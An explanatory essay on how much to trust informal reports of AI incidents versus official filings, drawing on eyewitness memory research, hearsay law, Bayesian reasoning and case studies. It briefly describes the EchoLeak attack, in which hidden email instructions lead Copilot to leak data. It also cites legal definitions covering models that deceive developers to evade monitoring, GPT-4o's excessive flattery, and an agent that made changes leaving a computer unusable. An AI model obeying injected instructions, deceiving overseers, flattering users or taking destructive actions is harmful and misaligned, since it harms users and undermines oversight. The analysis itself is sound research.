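# Weighing informal reports of AI incidents against official records: what eyewitness research shows

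## Who reports AI incidents, and why memory research bears on them

An AI incident is a case of harm that an AI system caused or helped to cause, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian or a facial recognition system leading police to arrest an innocent person. Very few of the people who study these incidents witnessed them, so they work from reports. A report here means one account of an incident, so an incident may have one report or many.

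Some of these accounts are informal reports, which users, bystanders or journalists made without any legal duty to do so. Others are accountable records, which companies or officials make under a duty and can be penalized for if the record is false or missing. Until recently, nearly everything the public knew about AI incidents came from informal reports. Several governments have now passed laws requiring some AI companies to report incidents, so a researcher may soon have both a news story and an official filing about the same event and need to decide how far to believe each.

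For about fifty years, psychologists have studied a similar problem, honest eyewitnesses who get things wrong, and they know a fair amount about how the errors arise. Whether their findings help with AI incidents depends first on who writes the reports.

### How the three main databases collect

The AI Incident Database, a project of a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone. According to the database, people who are unsure whether an event qualifies should submit it anyway, and two editors then decide what to do with each submission. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives their loose working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry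 means that somebody has publicly made a claim, not that the editors have confirmed it.

Every incident in the database needs at least one source, and all sources must be public. Most are press stories, and some are legal allegations or other public disclosures. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, roughly four per incident, from about 1,200 web domains.

The person who submits a report to the AI Incident Database is seldom a witness. The database's tally credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, all anonymous contributors together with 156, and the next named person with 93. In most cases, then, submitting means passing on a link to something somebody else wrote. The earliest entries came about in much the same way. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant turned two existing lists of links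 into search terms and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of Google results. The maintainers therefore warn that the collection represents "public incidents", the ones notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

The number of entries in an incident database depends partly on how editors decide where one incident stops and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues point to an entry on a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The published reports did not give enough detail to tell the crashes apart, so one entry covers them all. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since an editor could treat it as one incident or as one for every family.

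The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that so far does without submitters. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and bundles those about the same happening into an "event". Large language models do the rest:

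- A small model discards events that look unrelated to AI harm. A larger one labels the remainder as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could have.
- The models then label each article separately, and the event takes whichever label is most common. If two articles out of three describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
- Another model writes the title, summary and severity from three articles in high-ranking outlets. It also compares the new event with the ten most similar ones on file and decides whether they belong together.

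Articles can be added to an event for only four days. The OECD says the system will probably wrongly record later articles as a separate event, so a correction printed two weeks afterwards may never be attached to the entry it corrects. The system processes about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD says in one place that about 10 of these are classified as incidents or hazards, and in another that about 30 are. It does not independently verify the stories. It plans to add an open submission process, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

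The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository, or AIAAIC. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, class it with the AI Incident Database as a voluntary, crowdsourced project. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the maintainers filter them and publish those they accept online. As its name suggests, AIAAIC also covers controversies, and automation that few people would call AI. Each entry describes a case and links to the coverage behind it, with no fixed number of links.

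Few AI incident reports come from companies. Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and they complain that independent databases often lack the information an engineer would need to learn from a failure.

### The official channels in December 2026

By Wei and Heim's count, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since joined them. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey treats the three state laws as a group and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

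The table lists the main channels in the United States and the EU, including two that cover more than the largest AI models.

| Channel | Who must file | Deadline | Who may read the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office, which may share it within government; closed to public-records requests |
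| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it within government; closed to public-records requests |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general, who may share it within government; closed to public-records requests |
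| EU AI Act, Article 73 (awaiting the high-risk rules) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | National authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
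| US crash-reporting order (as amended June 2025) | Named makers and operators of automated vehicles | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some lesser ones | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |

A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a small group of companies do. What it must report is a "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version printed before final passage, recognises four kinds:

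- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and death or injury follows;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one with the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

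Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those of the other two states. These definitions set high thresholds, and an AI agent's break-in that injures nobody can fail to meet them.

The states' reporting deadlines start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. New York's 72 hours start earlier, once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade. Illinois uses the same trigger as New York. In all three states, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police.

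The filings may contain little detail. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, which a company could provide in a paragraph. Members of the public may also report, though the agencies have to review only what developers send. California's portal is already open, and the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office, invites both groups to file confidentially. Outsiders will eventually see a yearly summary that removes names and combines cases. The State of California lists its first summary as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by 1 January 2029.

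New York and Illinois require frontier developers of any size to report AI incidents. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, face fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for a later one.

It is unclear when reporting begins in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine appears to place it in January 2028, together with the duty to publish a safety framework, but the bill's reporting section contains no such delay, which would make it January 2027. California may also change its rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, includes a recommendation, not yet law, to expand incident reporting.

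Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on how to report them (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In July 2026, however, the EU adopted an amending regulation. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that it moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and the deadline for other high-risk systems to August 2028. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, providers will probably file few reports under it before then. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, does not depend on that timetable.

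The American crash order is the oldest of these channels and the most open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, first issued it in 2021. It covers self-driving vehicles and those with driver assistance that a human must supervise. The agency posts the filings online after removing what companies successfully claim as confidential. Cars are therefore the easiest place to start comparing news stories with accountable records. Under the state AI laws, outsiders will usually have only the news story.

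### Taking in, keeping and recalling

Many informal reports of AI incidents rely on someone's memory. Psychologists commonly divide remembering into three steps, and an account can go wrong at each.

The first step in memory is encoding, or taking in what happens. People notice only part of an event, and their expectations influence which part. A driver, for example, may be looking at the mirror when the car brakes without warning. The second step is storage. Details fade over days and weeks, and what the person reads or hears in the meantime can mix with what is left. The third step is retrieval, when the person rebuilds the event from what remains, helped by cues such as the wording of a question.

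Contamination is a change in a witness's memory or account caused by information encountered after the event. It can happen to an honest witness through a leading question, a news story or a conversation with someone else who was there.

The classic demonstration is a pair of experiments that Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974. In the first, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and answered questions about each, including how fast the cars were going. Each group got the speed question with a different verb. Students who heard that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles per hour on average, those who heard "hit" estimated 34, and those who heard "contacted" estimated about 32.

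The verb may have swayed students who were unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 mph, without changing their memory of the crash. Loftus and Palmer ran the second experiment to find out whether the verb also affected memory. They showed 150 students a short film of a crash, then asked 50 of them about the speed using "smashed", asked another 50 using "hit", and did not ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film.

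| Speed question a week earlier | Reported broken glass | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| "Smashed" | 16 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| "Hit" | 7 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| No speed question | 6 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Hearing the verb "smashed" once in a question about speed roughly doubled the share of people who later remembered broken glass that was never there, even though the question had not mentioned glass. But two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly, and six people who were not asked about speed also reported glass. The wording made errors on one detail more common, but it did not make the witnesses useless. The experiment also tested students who watched film and had nothing at stake, so it cannot establish the error rate for people whose own car has crashed.

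Psychologists have also disputed whether misleading information changes a witness's memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that it need not damage the original memory, because people may never have taken in the detail, or may repeat the suggestion because they trust whoever made it. This matters less for reading an incident report than for a theory of memory, since the account is wrong either way. Contamination, as defined here, therefore covers changes in the account as well as in the memory.

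Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. That evening the puzzled driver looks online, where other owners say the software brakes for shadows. A week later a journalist asks, "What was the shadow like?" The driver may sincerely describe one. The journalist prints the description, someone submits the article to an incident database, and the entry now includes the shadow.

### Where the comparison strains

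The first limit is that journalists, who were not witnesses, wrote most of the reports in these databases and all of those in the OECD's monitor. Memory research covers how people remember events and answer questions about them. It covers much less of what happens afterwards, when a writer picks the most striking quotation or rewrites a rival's story. Some reports involve no eyewitness at all because they are based on a lawsuit, a company statement or a researcher's test of a product. Readers therefore need to check whether a report draws on an eyewitness account before applying findings about witnesses to it.

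The second limit is that much eyewitness research grew out of wrongful convictions and is about how well people recognise a stranger's face, often in a police lineup. Someone who complains about a chatbot has no face to pick out, so advice on running lineups is of little use. An exception may be wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, where a human witness may also have looked at the suspect's photograph. The more relevant research, such as the Loftus and Palmer experiments, covers memory for events and for what people said, and how later information affects both.

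No published work appears to apply eyewitness research directly to AI incident databases. Paeth and colleagues write at length about uncertainty in incident reports, but they attribute it to causes other than memory: technical facts that outsiders cannot get, lost or destroyed logs, and the difficulty of showing that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. Applying eyewitness research to AI incidents is therefore an inference, which assumes that people remember an encounter with an AI system much as they remember other events. That assumption is much safer for a driver describing a crash, since the laboratory task was nearly the same, than for someone recounting three months of conversation with a chatbot.

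## The case for giving accountable records more weight

When a news story and an official filing disagree about an AI incident, one sensible policy is to believe the filing unless there is a reason not to. Unlike a driver who talks to a journalist, whoever filed it had a duty to report and may be penalized for false statements.

The support for this policy comes mainly from the law of evidence, with little from memory experiments. The students in Loftus and Palmer's experiments had no legal duty to report, so the results cannot show whether a duty would have made them more accurate. Company employees also have ordinary memories, and an engineer who has sat through a week of meetings about an incident may pick up colleagues' mistakes. Judges, however, have spent two centuries deciding which written records to accept from people who are not in court, and explaining their decisions.

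### Hearsay, and what stands in for cross-examination

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Suppose a passenger tells a friend that the car ran a red light. It is hearsay if the friend repeats this in court to prove that the light was red, but not if the friend repeats it only to prove that the passenger was still conscious, because then the color of the light does not matter.

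American courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The advisory committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, explained why in notes to the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). Witnesses can perceive, remember or describe events wrongly. Courts guard against this by putting them under oath, having them testify in person and letting the other side cross-examine them. Modern lawyers put most emphasis on cross-examination, though the committee called the faith in it a "belief, or perhaps hope". If the driver who came to remember a shadow after reading other owners' posts testified in court, a lawyer could ask when shadows first came up, a chance that readers of the news story don't have.

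Nearly all AI incident reports, including official filings, would be hearsay if offered in court to prove what happened. The committee pointed out that a good deal of hearsay may be better than a good deal of live testimony, and that it would be folly to refuse imperfect evidence when there is no other kind. Courts therefore admit hearsay when the circumstances make up for the missing cross-examination.

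The committee also considered letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay individually. It kept fixed categories because individual rulings would depend too much on the judge and lawyers could not predict them. An editor with thousands of incident reports has a similar reason to want a default for each type of record.

When a court admits a record, the judge or jury may consider it but must decide how far to believe it. Using the hearsay exceptions to decide how much weight a report deserves therefore goes beyond their legal purpose, although a reason to think a record trustworthy enough for a jury to consider is usually also a reason to believe it.

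### Why courts accept records made under a duty

Two exceptions matter most for AI filings. Rule 803(6) covers business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The organisation must also have kept it as part of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. Rule 803(8) covers public records, which include an office's account of its own activities, things an official observed while under a legal duty to report them, and, in civil cases, the findings of a legally authorised investigation.

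The best-known defence of these exceptions comes from John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar whose treatise on evidence is still cited by courts. *The Hearsay Exception for Public Records in Federal Criminal Trials* (Alexander, 1983) summarises his view that every hearsay exception requires both circumstances that make the statement probably trustworthy and some necessity for using it. With public records, the necessity is that officials would have little time for their jobs if they had to testify about everything they wrote down.

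Wigmore argued that courts should trust business records because merchants already stake their money on them. A large firm cannot check every employee's entry, yet it relies on its books when it invests and calculates. Wigmore saw no sense in courts being more suspicious than the people with the most to lose, and told judges to "cease to be pedantic and endeavor to be practical". But Wigmore asked only for "provisional confidence" in such records.

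Judges had long been pedantic about business records. Until 1815, a New York shopkeeper could not use the shop's own ledger to prove that a customer owed money. After that, the ledger was acceptable only if the shopkeeper had no clerk and met other conditions. That rule lasted until 1928, though by then it made little sense for a company with hundreds of clerks.

In its notes to the *Rules of Evidence*, the advisory committee collected four explanations for why business records are unusually reliable:

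- somebody systematically checks them;
- people who make the same kind of entry again and again develop habits of precision;
- the business itself relies on them;
- the person making the entry has a duty, as part of a continuing job, to get it right.

For public records, the committee gave a simpler reason. It assumed that officials do their duty properly and are unlikely to remember the details without the record. Alexander adds that an official who handles many similar cases may have written a more reliable account than they could give from memory in court. Here the legal argument overlaps with memory research, since writing a record promptly leaves less time for details to fade or for other people's versions to mix in.

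Penalties for false statements play a smaller part in this reasoning than one might expect, and the committee's list omits them. Grossman and Shapiro (1990), in *The Admission of Government Fact Findings Under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8)(C)*, quote the usual view that an official's duty to be accurate is normally enough motivation. But knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and that should cover such statements in a carmaker's crash filing.

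Automated-vehicle crash filings fit these reasons fairly well, because companies file them repeatedly and, for serious crashes, promptly. Filings under the state AI laws fit less well. A "critical safety incident" ought to be rare, so the employee who reports one may never have done it before and have no habit of precision. The remaining reasons to trust these filings are duty and promptness. The committee noted that some courts had accepted accident reports because a statute required them, reasoning that the writer was addressing the regulator and not preparing for a lawsuit. This seems to be the closest precedent for state AI filings.

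A developer's logs fit the business exception better than its filings do. Software makes the entries routinely, the company uses them to run and repair its service, and the committee expressly counted computer storage as a form of record.

If an organisation routinely records a certain kind of event, courts accept the lack of an entry as evidence that no such event happened. This would be an advantage over news coverage, which may omit an event only because no journalist was interested. A missing entry is not yet much use as evidence about AI incidents, because the state reporting systems are new and outsiders cannot search them.

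These arguments all rest on experience, and nobody in these debates measured how often records were wrong. Alexander notes that two other scholars of evidence, Morgan and Maguire, argued in 1937 that no coherent theory explained all the exceptions. They thought some were historical accidents.

### When an officer writes down what a bystander said

John Johnson died when his motorcycle collided with a truck at an intersection in New York. Witnesses at the trial disagreed sharply about how it happened. The truck's owners, who were the defendants, offered a policeman's report of the accident as evidence. The trial judge refused it, and the owners appealed on that ground alone.

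New York's highest court unanimously upheld the judge. In *Johnson v. Lutz*, Judge Hubbs (1930) wrote that the policeman had not seen the accident. His report came from people who were at the scene when he arrived, and it did not show whether they had seen the collision or heard about it from someone else. Hubbs held that the 1928 law on business records covered what people write as part of their duty and what they learn from others who also have a duty to tell them, but not what a stranger chose to say.

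The federal committee adopted the same limit. It wrote that "an essential link is broken" if the person who supplies the information has no duty to do so, even if an officer copies the statement down perfectly. Most courts agreed, although the committee lists Wigmore among those who did not. New York courts still follow the rule, according to the New York Appellate Digest, which summarises the state's appeal decisions. Under that rule, information that a police officer did not personally observe is admissible only if the informant had a business duty to give it or another hearsay exception applies.

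The rule also applies when someone reports to a higher government body than the police. In *Colvin v. United States*, a man named Tso had given an account to a government committee investigating an accident. A federal appeals court called his account hearsay because nothing in the record suggested that he was more than a bystander or had any duty to report to the committee.

A regulator's file on an AI incident may contain the same mixture. Suppose a driver complains to a road-safety agency that a car braked for no reason, and the agency asks the manufacturer about it. The resulting file might include these passages:

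| What the file says | Who supplied it | Did they have a duty to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency received a complaint on 3 March | An agency clerk | Yes |
| The car braked hard on an empty road | The driver | No |
| The car's data show full braking at 6:04 p.m. | A company engineer answering the agency | Yes |
| A passenger in the car hurt her neck | The driver, by phone, to the company | No |

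The file is good evidence that the agency received a complaint. It is only as reliable as the driver's word on whether the road was empty, and a reader should give that statement no more weight than if it had appeared in a newspaper. The injury is easier to misread because it appears in the company's official answer. The company had a duty to pass on what it knew, but the driver had no duty when speaking to the company. Anyone who wants to rely on accountable records therefore has to check who first made each statement.

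If the agency investigates, its conclusions may deserve more trust than the complaint. Grossman and Shapiro list civil cases in which courts admitted official findings that relied partly on outsiders, including eyewitnesses to a car accident and women who suffered toxic shock syndrome. The justification assumes that officials choose carefully which outsiders to believe. Grossman and Shapiro call this assumption dubious and would prefer to let the other side question the investigator. A database editor could at least record whether an agency investigated a complaint or merely filed it.

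### How a record can lose its advantage

Under the current text of *Rule 803*, the exception for public records does not cover an otherwise qualifying record if the opposing party shows that its source "or other circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness". The exception for business records has nearly the same condition.

Before 2014, courts disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. An amendment that year put it on the party objecting to the record. The committee's note in the United States Code (2021) adds that the objector need not bring new evidence. It may be enough to point out that the record was prepared with a lawsuit in mind and favours whoever prepared it. The standard example is *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 Supreme Court case about a railroad's own accident report.

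Courts are even more suspicious when the state is prosecuting someone. Alexander explains that the usual assumptions about official accuracy are open to serious dispute when government agents write a report to convict someone. Jessica Smith's *Hearsay Exceptions* gives examples from North Carolina, which has a parallel rule. An undercover officer's notes about alleged drug deals with the defendant are inadmissible if the officer does not testify. The exclusion does not cover routine booking records from the same police force, because nobody writes them to win a case.

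A reader of AI filings can apply the same test. If a developer files a report blaming an injured user after hearing from the user's lawyer, that report should get little extra weight for being official. A report in which the developer admits a serious fault should get more than usual. The federal rules have a separate exception for statements against the speaker's interest when the speaker is unavailable, because a reasonable person would make such a statement only if they believed it.

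The most defensible version of this position is that accountable records should initially get more weight than informal reports, but can lose that advantage. This view does not assume that companies are honest.

### The same preference in California's law

Under California's SB 53, developers and members of the public report incidents through the same system, but their reports are treated differently. Under section 22757.13(d), the state's emergency office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public, so the provision does not require it to review any public reports.

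The difference affects the yearly summary, which has to cover incidents the office has reviewed. An incident known only from a public report that nobody opened would therefore not appear. The shared form also includes a question about whether the incident involved a company's internal use of its model, which a member of the public could rarely know.

This distinction is weak evidence about credibility. The section gives no reason for it, and workload is an obvious possible reason, since California has tens of millions of residents and few frontier developers report to it. Still, the effect is what supporters of accountable records would want.

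### What the developer can see and the public cannot

A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the hearsay rules, is that developers know more. A user sees the chatbot's answer, but the developer may also have the hidden instructions it gave the model, the web pages the model read before answering, and a list of what changed in a recent update.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to find the cause of an incident involving an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser. They group it under three headings:

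- **Activity logs.** These record everything that went into and came out of the system, including the user's and developer's instructions, outside material such as emails, the model's written reasoning, and its actions, all with timestamps.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact version and settings, a history of changes to the model and the code around it, and sometimes access to the system itself so that they can rerun the incident.
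- **Tool information.** This covers which tools the agent had, what it could do with them, how it got permission and what errors came back.

Public databases hold almost none of this information, as Ezell and colleagues note, because the news articles they draw on lack it. The databases can be used to count incidents by industry or type of harm, but usually not to find out what went wrong.

The main example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories describe the attack and show that Copilot's filters missed it. They do not establish whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.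 These faults would probably need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

Developers can also struggle to identify the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Any user could notice the flattery, but only OpenAI could compare the update with the previous version. Even then, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined.

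Logs are also available only for a limited time. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. A company that reports by its legal deadline will normally still have any logs it kept, but a journalist who asks three months later may find that nobody has them.

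However, a developer's access improves a filing only if the developer uses it. A developer can complete California's form without consulting a log. If it learns more after filing, it may amend its report, but the law does not require it to. Ezell and colleagues warn that companies have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and they want developers to include redacted logs in incident reports and keep fuller ones for investigators. Until regulators require something similar, the argument from access shows only that developers could write the better report.

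Some outsiders also have logs. Ezell and colleagues mention Buck Shlegeris, who let an AI agent connect to a computer on a home network and then walked away. The agent made changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris's public post about this is an informal report, but he was running the agent through a homemade program that passed its commands along, so he was well placed to see what it had done. Users can also tell without a log that their computer no longer works. The developer's advantage is largest in explaining why a system failed, and much smaller in establishing whether anyone came to harm.

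## The case for trusting many independent reports

Several users without logs can provide better evidence of whether an AI incident happened than one company that has them. Each user may be quite unreliable, but if their mistakes are independent, they are unlikely to all describe the same failure unless it occurred. This argument rests on probability theory that French mathematicians worked out about two hundred years ago, and it does not depend on users being careful or companies lying.

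### Multiplying the evidence

The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it did not. Write H for "the incident happened" and R for "somebody reported it". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives the probability of H after the report as P(H) × P(R | H) / P(R), where the bar means "given". The same formula works for "not H". Dividing one by the other gets rid of P(R) and leaves:

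odds after the report = prior odds × P(R | H) / P(R | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if the incident happened than if it did not.

When a second report arrives, the reader repeats the step, starting from the new odds. Strictly, the second ratio has to allow for the first report, since someone who has read a complaint may be readier to make one. Reports are independent if their errors have no common cause, given what really happened. The first report then makes no difference to the second ratio, and the reader can simply multiply:

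posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio n

Independent reports may still resemble each other because they describe the same event, like ten drivers' accounts of a crash they all saw. The multiplication fails when the reports share a source of error, as when ten articles repeat one mistaken post.

Suppose a user reports an incident with probability 0.6 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. This user is a poor witness, because a report is only 3 times as likely if the incident happened as if it did not. A company files an official record with probability 0.9 if the incident happened and 0.01 if it did not, a ratio of 90. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the incident happened.

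| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability that the incident happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One informal report | 3 | 3% |
| Three informal reports | 27 | 21% |
| Four informal reports | 81 | 45% |
| One official record | 90 | 47% |
| Five informal reports | 243 | 71% |
| Five informal reports and the official record | 21,870 | 99.5% |

Five poor witnesses together provide stronger evidence than the good record. These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If users make false reports with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.5, five reports make the reader only 7% confident, and it takes twelve to outweigh the record.

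The table also leaves out users who could have reported but did not. On the original numbers, each such user's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.8, or one half. The 71% figure therefore holds only if the five people who reported were the only ones who could have. Eight silent users would almost exactly cancel the five reports.

A company's silence counts for more. If it would file a report on nine incidents in ten and files nothing, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.99, and the reader's estimate drops from 71% to about 20%. It would then take seven informal reports to make the incident more likely than not. So where companies reliably file and outsiders can see that they have not, that silence should usually outweigh reports from five users. Informal reports are worth most where companies have no duty to file, or often fail to, because their silence then means little.

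### Voters, urns and witnesses who may be guessing

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one voter, and approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. The same mathematics applies when witnesses disagree. If they are all equally reliable, each witness against a claim cancels one in favour, so only the difference in number between the two sides matters.

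Pierre-Simon Laplace applied probability to testimony in an essay for general readers in 1814. In one of his examples, a ball is drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says it was white. The likelihood ratio is 9 and the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the chance that the ball was white is still below 1%. Four independent witnesses with the same accuracy, all saying it was white, would raise that chance to about 87%.

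Laplace assumed a witness with a known error rate, but real witnesses' error rates are unknown. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann therefore treated reliability as another unknown in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In one of their models, a witness either reports what happened or answers at random, and the reader does not know which. When independent witnesses agree, the reader becomes more confident in both the event and the witnesses' reliability.

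In this model, odd details are also persuasive because a guesser is unlikely to come up with them. Take a witness who is equally likely to be reliable or guessing. If a guesser says "yes" half the time, the ratio is 3, as in the table. If a guesser would make the claim only once in a hundred times, the ratio is 101. A peculiar event is less likely to begin with, but the reader allows for that only once, while each new independent witness multiplies the odds by 101. Even from prior odds of 1 to 10,000, three independent reports of the same peculiar detail raise the probability to about 99%. Three vague complaints with a ratio of 3 each, starting from odds of 1 to 100, raise it only to 21%.

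An editor could weigh such reports without calculating anything. Three users' reports that a chatbot "got worse" are weak evidence. If all three say that it put Thai words into English answers, and none of them had heard of the others, it almost certainly did.

### How the Titanic sank

The sinking of the Titanic on 15 April 1912 is a rare case with both many witnesses and physical evidence that settles who was right. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain had to decide whether the ship broke in two before sinking. The *Report* of the United States Senate Inquiry acknowledged "many conflicting statements" but concluded that the ship "sank intact". The *Report* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry said flatly that it did not break, citing a single answer from Second Officer Charles Lightoller.

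In 1985 an expedition found the Titanic's bow and stern about 2,000 feet apart. *The Breakup of Titanic*, an engineering study by Mengot and Woytowich (2009), explains that this discovery confirmed the ship had broken near the surface.

The psychologist Todd Riniolo and colleagues saw this as a test of eyewitness memory, and in 2003 they published *An Archival Study of Eyewitness Memory of the Titanic's Final Plunge*. In *The Facts*, Wormstedt (2003) separately counted what each witness told the two inquiries. Fourteen people said the ship broke apart and four said it sank in one piece. The other 74 did not say or did not know, in many cases because nobody asked them.

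Condorcet's rule shows roughly how much evidence the inquiries discarded. The four witnesses who said the ship did not break cancel out four of the fourteen who said it did, leaving ten. Even if each witness was right only 60% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten independent witnesses give a combined ratio of about 58. A reader who began with no opinion would end up 98% sure that the ship broke.

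Some of the fourteen were hesitant, such as Edward Brown, a steward who thought the bow had fallen off but said he might be wrong. Others were definite. Edward Buley, a seaman about 200 yards away, was asked how he knew and answered that "we could see the afterpart afloat, and there was no forepart to it".

The British commissioner, Lord Mersey, had heard "over and over again" that the Titanic's stern settled back onto the water, and said he had difficulty seeing how it could. Lightoller told him that the ship "did not and could not have broken in two". Third Officer Herbert Pitman argued that a broken-off stern would have stayed afloat. Both officers had watched the sinking, but their testimony also included their prior beliefs about what a ship could do. Mersey seems to have already shared those beliefs, so hearing them from the officers may have led him to count them twice.

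Lightoller and Pitman also worked for the company that owned the ship. Wormstedt suspects that they worried about their jobs, but admits there is no way to know. Thomas Dillon, another of the four, had correctly described the break-up in interviews but then told the British inquiry that it had not happened, according to Encyclopedia Titanica's *The Titanic break up*.

The comparison with AI incidents is loose, because all these witnesses testified at official hearings. The case is about whether to count witnesses or defer to the most senior ones. The witnesses' independence is also uncertain. The fourteen watched from at least seven different lifeboats, but the survivors then spent several days together on the rescue ship.

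The same witnesses did badly at estimating how many people each lifeboat had carried. When the United States Senate Inquiry added up the lowest figure any survivor gave for each boat, the total was still far above the number of people the rescue ship picked up. Nearly everyone had overestimated, perhaps because a boat in the dark feels fuller than it is, so more witnesses of that kind would not have helped.

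### When Claude's answers got worse

In late summer 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that its answers had got worse, and Anthropic later confirmed that something was wrong. The dates and causes in this table come mostly from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September.

| Date in 2025 | What users could notice | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
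| Early August | Some answers seem worse, and complaints begin | From 5 August, a routing error sends 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers |
| 25–26 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Anthropic introduces two more bugs, a server misconfiguration and a change that exposes a hidden compiler fault |
| 29–31 August | Complaints spike | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads its traffic worsens the routing error, which reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
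| 8 September | Anthropic announces that it has found and fixed two problems | The compiler fault, one of those two problems, goes on affecting an older model called Opus 3 until 12 September |

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. The company's benchmarks, spot checks and trials of changes on small groups all missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to bad conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so the developer's great advantage, its logs, was hard to use until users complained. User reports led Anthropic to the problem with Opus 3.

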